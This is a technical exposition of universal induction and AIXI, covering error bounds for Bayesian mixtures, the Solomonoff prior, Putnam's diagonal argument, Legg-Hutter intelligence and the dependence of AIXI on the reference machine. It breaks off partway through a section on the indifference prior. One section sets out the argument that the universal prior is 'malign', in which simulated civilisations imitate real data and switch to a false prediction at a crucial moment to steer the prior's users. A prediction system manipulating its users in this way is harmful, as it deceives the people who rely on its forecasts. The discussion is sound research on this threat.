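A bound on prediction error follows in a few steps. By dominance, the logarithm of μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) / ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) is at most ln(1/w(μ)). The chain rule splits this logarithm into a sum with one term per cycle, ln[μ(eₜ | …) / ξ(eₜ | …)]. Averaged over the percepts that μ might produce in cycle t, this term becomes the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities. Relative entropy is never smaller than the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Therefore

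expected total of Σₑ (μ(e | …) − ξ(e | …))² over all cycles ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Hutter proves this bound in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* for sequences that the predictor cannot influence. The same proof steps work for an agent with a fixed policy, because its action probabilities are the same under μ and ξ and cancel in the ratio.

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of cycles. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1000, the expected total squared error over an infinite lifetime is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. The predicted probability of any given percept can then be wrong by more than 0.1 in at most 691 cycles on average. Halving the prior weight raises the bound by only ln 2, or about 0.69. In the two-arm example, an agent that tries a paying arm has a squared error of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 on the first pull and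 none afterwards, which is within the bound of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92.

Hutter extends the bound to some cases in which M does not contain μ. If M contains an environment whose total relative entropy from μ is at most c, the bound becomes the logarithm of 1 over that environment's weight, plus c. Even a close approximation can fail this condition. The relative entropy between a fair coin and one with a 51% chance of heads grows by about 0.0002 with every toss, so no constant c is large enough for an endless sequence. If M instead contains a continuous range of biases, Hutter's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

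David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger kind of convergence in 1962. Suppose every event that has probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ, as dominance guarantees. Then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between the conditional probabilities that ξ and μ give to any event shrinks to zero. The events can concern the whole infinite future, such as whether all ravens observed from now on will be black. Leike uses this result, known as merging of opinions, to show that the value an agent expects from its own policy approaches the policy's true value.

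Merging in this strong sense depends on giving μ a positive weight. A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives each individual bias weight zero. The agent still learns the probability of heads on the next toss. But if the true bias is 0.7, the agent always assigns probability zero to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly 0.7, even though the true probability of this is 1.

All these results are on-policy, meaning they cover predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. In the two-arm example with γ = 0.3, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe arm. Its predictions for that arm are perfect, so its total error is zero. Its belief about the other arm stays at 0.4 forever, and if that arm would have paid, the agent receives half of what it could have earned. The agent correctly estimates that its own policy is worth 0.5, so nothing it sees contradicts that estimate. *Open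 Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes the convergence results for active agents as much weaker than those for passive prediction.

### Pareto optimality

No policy can be best in every candidate environment, but Hutter (2002) proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value across environments. Because every weight is positive, a policy that matched it everywhere and beat it somewhere would have a higher average, which is impossible.

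The two-arm example over ten cycles shows how much this excludes:

| Policy | Total if the uncertain arm pays 1 | Total if it pays 0 | Total in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the safe arm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try the uncertain arm once, then use the better arm | 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Always use the uncertain arm | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Always using the uncertain arm is not Pareto optimal, because trying it once does equally well in one environment and better in the other. Always using the safe arm is Pareto optimal, even though it is worth much less in the mixture. It would be Bayes-optimal if the paying environment had a prior weight of 0.05, because trying the uncertain arm would then be worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.5 = 4.775, which is less than the safe arm's value. Pareto optimality can exclude even fewer policies in larger classes, and Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in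 the class of all computable environments.

Balanced Pareto optimality also considers the size of gains and losses. If an agent switches from the Bayes-optimal policy to any other, its total weighted gain in some environments cannot exceed its total weighted loss in the others. In the example, switching from trying the arm once to always using the safe arm gains 0.5 in the environment with weight 0.6 and loses 5 in the environment with weight 0.4. The weighted gain is 0.3 and the weighted loss is 2.

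Hutter presents balanced Pareto optimality as stricter than ordinary Pareto optimality, and it does rule out the first policy in the table under the original prior. But it amounts to requiring the highest average value under the agent's own weights, which the Bayes-optimal policy has by definition. Leike objects that the condition is entirely subjective because it depends on the choice of prior.

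### Learning to act optimally throughout a class

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, for every environment μ in the class, its average reward per cycle approaches that of an optimal agent that knows μ from the start as their lifetimes grow. Hutter's main theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

The proof uses the shortfall of a policy in an environment, meaning the optimal value minus the value that the policy achieves. Let B be the Bayes-optimal policy and C any other policy. Then

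w(μ) × (shortfall of B in μ) ≤ weighted sum of B's shortfalls ≤ weighted sum of C's shortfalls.

The left inequality holds because shortfalls are never negative, so the term for μ cannot be larger than the whole sum. The right inequality holds because B has the highest weighted average value. If C is self-optimising, its average shortfall per cycle goes to zero in every environment, and so does the weighted sum. Dividing by the fixed positive number w(μ) shows that B's average shortfall in μ also goes to zero.

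Dividing by w(μ) can weaken the guarantee for an environment the agent considers unlikely. Suppose again that the paying arm has a prior weight of 0.05. The policy of trying the arm once never loses more than 0.5 in total, so the theorem limits the Bayes-optimal agent's loss to 0.5/0.05 = 10. An agent with a lifetime of 18 cycles never tries the arm, so it loses 9 if the arm would have paid, which is close to the limit. An agent with a lifetime of 20 cycles tries the arm at once.

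This version of the theorem compares agents with longer and longer fixed lifetimes rather than following a single agent as it learns. Hutter therefore proves a second version for discounted rewards. Suppose there is a sequence of policies, one that the agent could adopt at each cycle k, whose value approaches the optimum in every environment of the class as k grows. Then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the optimum in the true environment, with probability 1. The condition has to hold for the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces. These are hard to describe in advance, so a proof of the condition usually has to cover every possible sequence of past actions.

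In this version the divisor is the posterior weight of μ, which could in principle shrink towards zero. Hutter rules this out by showing that the expected value of 1/w(μ | h) under μ never increases from one cycle to the next. The weight of the true environment therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its initial value.

### Which classes qualify

The main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Hutter calls a process ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often, though other authors often require this of every policy. Under Hutter's definition, the agent can always return to any state, so no early mistake does permanent damage.

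Hutter uses a simple policy to show that a self-optimising policy exists for this class. An agent with a lifetime of m cycles acts at random for about m^(2/3) cycles, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the policy that is best according to those estimates. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it explores for about 10,000, or 1% of its life. The errors in its estimates shrink with the square root of the number of exploratory cycles, so they are also of the order of 1%. Both the share of life spent exploring and the estimation errors go to zero as the lifetime grows. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent must also approach the optimum, although it does not follow this schedule. Since the theorem covers countable classes, M can contain, for example, all ergodic processes whose transition probabilities are rational numbers.

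Bandits and classification tasks are also special cases of ergodic processes. Hutter adds that self-optimising policies exist for some classes outside this group, including certain partially observable processes and repeated games.

For discounted rewards, the agent's effective horizon must also grow without limit, which it does not do under geometric discounting. If γ = 0.9 and the uncertain arm has only a 0.01 prior weight of yielding reward, its Gittins index is about 0.09, so the agent will never try it instead of a safe arm that yields 0.5. If the reward in cycle k instead has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. The same agent then uses the safe arm for 195 cycles and tries the other in cycle 196, or equally well in cycle 197, because by then one lost reward matters little compared with everything the agent could still gain.

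Hutter's theorem does not apply to a class of environments in which the agent can make mistakes that it cannot foresee or undo. Suppose that in one environment, pressing a red button at the start gives a reward of 1 forever and pressing a blue button gives 0 forever, while in another environment the buttons are reversed. Every policy that is certain to earn 1 in one of them earns 0 in the other, so no policy is self-optimising for a class that contains both. The class of all computable environments contains both, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI is self-optimising for that class.

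## The universal prior

The bounds on a mixture's errors hold for any countable class of hypotheses and any positive weights. In his theory of induction, Ray Solomonoff chose a class and weights for predicting data about which nothing specific is known. The class contains all computable hypotheses, and the weights favour shorter programs. At this stage, the predictor only observes a sequence of symbols and takes no actions.

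Because the class is infinite, its members need unequal weights with a finite sum. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) compares ways to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s from a list of rules, one of which is right. With a million rules, a predictor that follows one rule until it fails, then moves to the next rule that fits the data, may make 999,999 mistakes. A majority vote among the rules that still fit makes at most 19, because every mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the list is infinite and the votes are weighted this way, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of the right rule.

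### Random bits in a universal machine

To get Solomonoff's weights, imagine feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and writes output symbols that it can never erase. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x.

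Each program in the sum ends at the last bit the machine reads before it finishes writing x. No such program is the beginning of another, so they are mutually exclusive and the sum is at most 1. Solomonoff induction gives the symbol a probability M(xa)/M(x) of coming next after x.

For example, suppose a toy machine has only four programs. Program 00 prints 0s forever, 010 prints 0101… forever, 0110 prints three 0s and then 1s forever, and 0111 prints two 0s and then nothing. Input that begins with 1 produces no output. The programs have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so M(0) = 1/2. The table shows the posterior weights as the predictor sees 0, 0, 0 and 1.

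| Data so far | 00 | 010 | 0110 | 0111 | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 000 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After 00, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only 5/6. The other 1/6 belongs to the program that has stopped.

### Kolmogorov complexity

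The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print 1 a million times. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that short. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum for M(x), so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

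No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above one million, contradicting that string's high complexity. K(x) can only be approximated from above, by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far.

Solomonoff arrived at this measure of complexity before Kolmogorov and independently of him. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Kolmogorov was interested in information and randomness, while Solomonoff wanted a theory of inductive reasoning.

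### The same prior as a mixture

A semimeasure is a probability-like function ν for which ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x), as in the toy example. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate each ν(x) from below with increasing values that converge to it, even if the error at each step is unknown. M has this property because we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p prints x.

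Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, defined a universal prior as a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. This has the same form as the earlier mixtures, with 2^(−K(ν)) as the prior weight.

The two definitions agree because a universal machine's input consists of a code for some machine T, followed by the input for T. Grouping the programs in M(x) by their codes gives

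M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of T's code) × (probability that T prints x from coin flips), summed over all machines T.

Every lower semicomputable semimeasure describes the output of some machine T fed with coin flips, so this sum is a mixture of all such semimeasures. The mixture includes random processes even though each program is deterministic, because the bits after the code for T supply the randomness. For example, if T copies its input to its output, the output is a sequence of fair coin flips. If the code for this T is 5 bits long, the mixture gives every 10-bit string a probability of at least 2^(−15).

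Researchers have long known that the definitions agree up to a constant factor, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes using them interchangeably as common practice. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that they define exactly the same class of priors. For every mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights, there is a universal machine whose M equals that mixture on every non-empty string.

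### Total error

The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the symbol that came next. If program 0110 generates the data in the toy example, the predictor's losses are 1, 0.42, 0.26 and 2.32 bits on the first four symbols and zero afterwards. The total is 4 bits, which is the length of the program. In general, the losses on a string x add up to −log₂ M(x), and M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(p)) if program p prints x. The total loss on a computable sequence is therefore at most the length of its shortest program.

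For a random process μ, the general bound on the expected total squared error was ln(1/w(μ)). With w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), it becomes

expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The bound for M has an additional constant that depends on the machine. If a 100-bit program specifies the process, the bound for ξ over an infinite sequence is about 69. Hutter notes that, for most processes, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

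Unlike a uniform prior, the universal prior gives positive weight to every computable value of a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias or the proportion of ravens that are black. Evidence can therefore confirm the hypothesis that all ravens are black.

### What the choice of machine can hide

Different universal machines give different complexities, but the difference is bounded. Suppose machine U can imitate machine V after reading a program of c bits. Any program for V then works on U with those c bits in front, so

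K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. For M, the additive constant becomes a factor, and M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) M_V(x).

For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity matters less as the data grow. If each can imitate the other with 1,000 extra bits, their complexities for a string of a million symbols differ by at most 0.001 bits per symbol. But the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given string, one can choose machines that make the difference arbitrarily large. A machine with a particular string built in can print it after reading a single bit. For any two universal priors, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge, though a computable process has probability zero of producing such a sequence.

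In Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, the constant determines the answer. The puzzle compares the rule that all emeralds are green with the rule that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones blue. The second rule is longer in English, but in a language with the words "grue" (green until 2020, then blue) and "bleen" (the reverse), it is just "all emeralds are grue", and the first rule is longer. Emeralds found before the switch fit both rules equally well, so they never change the ratio of weights set by the choice of language.

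Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary when the sequence is shorter than a typical program for imitating one machine on another. The proposed remedy is to put all existing scientific knowledge before the data, which makes the string long. This reduces the effect of the choice of machine, but only among reasonable machines. Hutter considers identifying "natural" universal machines the most important, and probably the hardest, of the open problems he lists.

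### Why semimeasures are unavoidable

The missing probability in the toy example came from a program that stopped. No general procedure can remove all such programs, because the halting problem is undecidable, and no program can list all and only the computable probability measures. Levin therefore enlarged the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list.

Every prior of this kind has some probability missing after every string. Wood and colleagues prove that after a string of length n, the missing share is at least

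c × 2^(−K(n)),

for some constant c > 0. To see why, take any program that prints at least those n symbols and put in front of it an instruction to stop after n symbols. Specifying n takes K(n) bits and the rest of the instruction takes a fixed number, so each program has a twin that stops, with a weight smaller by only that factor. If the fixed part takes 20 bits and n takes 10, the missing share is at least 2^(−30). It is larger at values of n with short descriptions, such as powers of two.

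A similar instruction can make the twin print one wrong symbol at step n and then continue. The probability that M gives to a wrong symbol therefore cannot shrink faster than about 2^(−K(n)), even when the data follow a simple rule. The total error is still finite, but the probability of a wrong symbol can rise again at later steps where n is easy to describe and K(n) is therefore small.

Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 shares out the missing probability among them. After 00 in the toy example, this raises the probability of another 0 from 5/6 to 1. Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that rescaling never lowers the probability of any string, so the error bounds still hold. But the result is no longer lower semicomputable. Some authors instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance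 or as the chance that the agent dies, while Sterkenburg regards it mainly as a formal necessity.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. He used it to argue against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to detect every computable pattern.

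For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p never learns. We can build it one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far and appending whichever bit p assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This procedure is computable because p is, and p never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. If p's probabilities have endless decimals, we can calculate them to within 0.1 and append the bit with the lower estimate, which then has a probability of at most 0.6 under p.

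For example, let p count the 0s and 1s so far, add one to each count, and predict by their proportions. At the start, each bit has probability 1/2, and the builder breaks the tie by writing 0. The predictor now gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the builder writes 1. The counts are then equal again, so the sequence continues 010101…, which most people could extend after a few symbols. A better predictor would learn this sequence easily, but some other computable sequence would defeat that predictor.

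A mixture of all computable measures does learn every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Solomonoff had already noted in 1964 that it was not computable. The class of computable measures therefore has no member that dominates all the others, but Levin's larger class includes M, which dominates all its other members. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, worked out which of seven such classes contain a member that dominates every member of another, and reduced the 49 combinations to four basic cases.

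### Whether the universal prior escapes

Sterkenburg argues that M does not meet a weakened version of both of Putnam's requirements, although it belongs to the class that it dominates. Prediction requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is not lower semicomputable even though M is. As the approximations to both numbers rise, their ratio can go up or down.

Leike and Hutter first proved this, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof by another diagonal argument. Suppose a program could approximate the predicted probabilities from below. We could then feed the predictor 1s until the approximations show that it gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because 111… is computable and M learns every computable sequence. We then insert a 0, return to feeding it 1s, and keep repeating the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a 1 a probability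 above 1/2 just before every 0. It therefore never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction.

The universal prior's predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to them, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one. A user must therefore decide when to stop computing approximations. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods does not solve the problem, because a version of Putnam's argument shows that none of them is universal for that class.

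One could drop the demand for computability and defend M only as a predictor that learns every computable process. Sterkenburg replies that Solomonoff's simpler mixture of computable measures also learns every such process, and has no missing probability. Using either predictor also means assuming that the data come from a computable source, which may be false.

Hutter defends that assumption by noting that the computable distributions include all of today's valid theories of physics. As for computation, most fundamental theories require approximation in practice, and Hutter regards universal induction as a "gold standard" for practical methods to aim at. Sterkenburg finds this standard too weak to guide anyone. Every computable method counts as an approximation to some universal prior if one chooses the machine and computational limits to suit it, and every such approximation loses the guarantee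 of learning all computable sequences.

Sterkenburg's argument refutes the claim that Solomonoff induction is a method someone could actually follow. The error bounds still hold as theorems about an ideal predictor, and the definition of AIXI requires only that ideal predictor.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The universal prior appears to justify it, because shorter programs have more weight and the resulting predictor learns every computable process. Sterkenburg objects that the simplicity may lie in how people write the prior down. Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that random bits from any computable source, not just fair coin flips, produce the same class of priors, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. For example, if a coin lands on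 1 with probability 0.9, program 1111 has weight 0.66 and program 0000 has weight 0.0001, although they are equally long. But some other universal machine produces exactly the same prior from a fair coin.

The proof that M learns every computable process uses only dominance, which any positive weights provide. Sterkenburg therefore sees no evidence that simplicity makes the predictions good. Occam's razor also gives little guidance for choosing a practical method, because every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language. The advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone justifies a particular language.

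Hutter argues that no other weights would give significantly better error bounds. For any other computable weights w with a finite sum, 2^(−K(ν)) is at least a fixed fraction of w(ν) for every hypothesis ν. Using the universal weights instead of w therefore loses at most a constant number of bits on any hypothesis, but using w instead of the universal weights has no such guarantee. This supports weighting by program length, although the constant can be large and depends on the machine. The argument also does not show that the world is more likely to be simple.

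Hutter also uses the weights to answer the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average if all data sequences are equally likely. In Solomonoff's theory, the data are the output of a universal machine fed random bits. This makes regular sequences far more likely than irregular ones, so there are patterns for a learner to find. Solomonoff induction still assumes something about the data, but only that they have some computable structure.

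### A prior over universal machines

Since the choice of machine matters, one might put a prior over the universal machines themselves. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each machine U a positive weight H(U), called the hyperprior, and predicts with

P(x) = Σ H(U) M_U(x), summed over the universal machines U.

Young proves that this produces the same class of priors. A mixture of universal priors is itself a universal prior. For the converse, let ξ be any universal prior and P any hierarchical mixture. Since ξ gives P some weight, subtracting a small multiple δP from ξ and rescaling the rest gives another universal prior ξ′. Then ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δP, so ξ is also a hierarchical mixture. Choosing a hyperprior therefore amounts to choosing a single universal machine, and Young acknowledges that the dependence on the machine remains.

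The hierarchy does help when the data are many separate sequences drawn independently from one source. Joining them into one long string would add information about their order, which may be irrelevant. Young instead multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gives to each sequence. If two machines start with equal weights, and one always gives the observed sequence four times the probability the other does, its weight is 1,024 times the other's after five sequences.

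The total log loss over the dataset then exceeds that of the true source by at most −log₂ H, where H is the source's weight in the hyperprior. If H is 2^(−20), the excess is at most 20 bits, or an average of 0.02 bits per sequence if the dataset has a thousand sequences.

This bound requires the source itself to have positive weight. Young suggests that if the hyperprior covers only universal machines and the source is not one of them, a program that imitates the source on a universal machine can take its place. This substitution does not give a fixed bound, because the random input must produce the imitating program again for every sequence. If the source always prints 0s, for example, every universal machine gives this output a probability below 1, so the total excess grows without limit, although the average per sequence still goes to zero. A hyperprior over all machines avoids the problem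 and yields the same class of priors.

### Could simulated agents bias the prior?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior could give weight to hypotheses containing agents who want to manipulate its users. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers people who use the prior for an important prediction, such as what a person will say after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple physics, where intelligent life might evolve. A civilisation there could realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions, and might want to influence them. It would try to make its universe output the same data those people observe, so that its program kept its weight. At a crucial moment, it would switch to a false prediction that served its aims. Mark Xu developed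 the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

The error bound limits this manipulation but does not rule it out, because a manipulator might need only one mistake and the bound does not restrict when mistakes happen. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, M can give the correct next bit a probability below 1/2 at most 1,000 times.

The argument depends on how long the competing programs are. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the users' world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria, and quotes a calculation by Wei Dai. Suppose both worlds have the same laws of physics and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. An honest program must specify the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and the location of the users' planet. A manipulated one must specify the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and the location of a simulation,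 so it may be about as long. The simulations together could then have far more weight than the real world. Even if each simulation took 40 more bits to specify, a trillion of them would have about the same weight as the original, since 2^40 is about a trillion.

One objection is that the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see what the program outputs. The rules for writing output are separate from the physics they can observe, so they cannot tell which events affect the output or whether an event will become a 0 or a 1. Christiano replies that they could try many possible channels using few resources. Most attempts would fail, but only a tiny fraction of the programs that simulate our universe output what a particular camera records, so the inhabitants would not need a high success rate either. The critic answers that committing resources to such guesses is irrational, so a program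 would need extra bits to produce a civilisation that did it.

The post that describes Adversaria began from the view that a sound prior would not be vulnerable to the manipulation. Its author came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is part of the world. Under this prior, the data could come from inside a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to point to a decision-maker's sensor. Manipulators who simulate only decision-makers don't need most of those bits.

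The same post lists many conditions that Adversaria has to meet. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because late times take more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other worlds, have enough computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators. A program also has to specify when the manipulation happens. Few moments have short descriptions, so hypotheses of manipulation lose weight as those moments pass without manipulation, though this may take many years. The post concludes that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, but this is a guess because nobody has calculated the program lengths involved.

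As a commenter on the post points out, limiting the running time of programs to exclude simulated civilisations would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis too, because simulating it takes so much computation. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff induction and follows from a more general argument. If so, changing the prior's formula would not be enough to remove the problem.

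## AIXI and its dependence on the universal machine

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Unlike Solomonoff's programs, which only print a sequence, each of these programs reads the agent's actions and writes percepts in response. It must write the percept for each cycle before it reads the next action.

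### The formula

Let U be a universal machine and m the agent's last cycle. After k − 1 cycles, AIXI as Hutter defines it takes the action aₖ that attains the first maximum in

max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

For any sequence of actions and percepts, past and future, the innermost sum in the formula includes only the programs that output those percepts in response to those actions. AIXI learns only by permanently eliminating programs that get a past percept wrong. Each remaining program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). The formula multiplies the total weight by the sum of the rewards from cycle k onwards, then sums over the possible percepts and maximises over the actions, as in expectimax. A true average over percepts would also require dividing by the total weight of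 the programs that fit the history, but this number is the same for every action and does not affect the choice.

For example, suppose an agent has a left and a right button and three cycles to live, and that U has only three programs.

| Program | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1 for pressing left, 0 for pressing right |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1 for pressing right, 0 for pressing left |
| 011 | 1/8 | 1 for the first press and for each change of button, otherwise 0 |

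The agent presses left and receives 1, which eliminates program 010. If it presses left again, program 00 gives a reward of 1 now and 1 in the last cycle, for a total of 2. Program 011 gives 0 now, but the agent then knows to change buttons and receives 1 in the last cycle. The weighted total is 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 1 = 5/8. If the agent presses right, it receives a total of 1 under program 00 and 2 under program 011, so the weighted total is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 = 1/2. AIXI therefore presses left.

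As with Solomonoff's prior, the mixture includes random environments even though each program is deterministic. One can also define AIXI by giving each lower semicomputable environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Discount weights can replace the fixed lifetime.

To specify AIXI completely, one still has to choose the lifetime or discount weights and the machine U. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only "slightly" on the machine, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI "essentially uniquely defined".

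### Prediction, games and optimisation

Hutter shows that several standard problems are special cases of AIXI's task. In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The agent needs no other observation, because it can work out the bit from its guess and the reward. An agent that knows the probabilities should guess the more likely bit each time, since its guesses do not affect the sequence.

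AIXI has to learn that its task is prediction, so its error bound is weaker than that of Solomonoff's predictor. Each wrong guess by Solomonoff's predictor eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. But some of AIXI's programs reward neither guess, so the programs that reward its best guess may have little weight. Hutter proves a bound for a version of AIXI that looks only one cycle ahead. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the programs that reward the right guess always have a total weight of at least about 2^(−K). AIXI chooses the guess with the most weight, so each error eliminates at least that much. Since the weights add up to at most 1, AIXI makes at most about 2^K errors. For K = 20, this is about a million, whereas the bound for Solomonoff's predictor is proportional to 20. Hutter suspected that AIXI does nearly as well but could not prove it.

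In a game such as chess, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, given only at the end. If the opponent plays perfectly, an agent that knows this will also play perfectly. AIXI has to learn the rules, which requires many games because the only informative reward in each game comes too late to use in that game. Hutter expects AIXI to begin with illegal moves, learn to avoid them because they lose immediately, and then learn to put off defeat. Eventually it would win by luck and learn that winning brings a higher reward. It could also learn to exploit a weak opponent. This account is informal, and Hutter offers no bound on how many games AIXI would need.

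AIXI can also search for the minimum of an unknown function. One of Hutter's examples is finding a molecule that tastes as much like strawberry as possible. The action is an input to try, and the reward is minus the function's value at that input. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, each with a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 such functions are equally likely. The agent tries input 0 and gets a value of 2. Input 1 has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one cycle ahead will choose 0 forever. But there is a 1/4 chance that input 1 has a value of 1. With n cycles left, staying with input 0 gives a total value of 2n, while trying input 1 and then using the better of the two gives an expected total of 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1). The second total is lower when n is more than 3, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will try input 1.

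### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's objective into a scale for comparing agents in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version, now called Legg-Hutter intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so they don't need a discount. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because a complex environment can be easy. For example, it might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

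On this scale, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, a single environment with a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation would score higher. Another of their examples shows why the measure averages over environments. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Answering yes wins the note in each of the first 12 rounds, but in the 13th it gets the player shot. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer given the evidence.

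*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights.

The sum that defines Υ(π) is the value of π in a mixture with weights 2^(−K(μ)). AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest value in such a mixture, so no agent can score higher if the measure and AIXI use the same universal machine. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence of its intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

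*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, still uses the measure to describe a range of possible AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs roughly as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. AIXI is the upper limit, which real systems can only approach. The report claims only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, since other agents can do better in particular environments. It adds that the choice of universal machine, though often considered irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice.

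Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could first train on sample environments. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines on which AIXI behaves arbitrarily badly.

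### The indifference prior

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, Leike and Hutter construct a machine U′ on which every policy is optimal. When there are two actions, 0 and 1, U′ first reads m bits, s₁…sₘ, and then an ordinary program for U. In each cycle k, it passes the agent's action to that program unchanged if sₖ = 0 and flipped if sₖ = 1.

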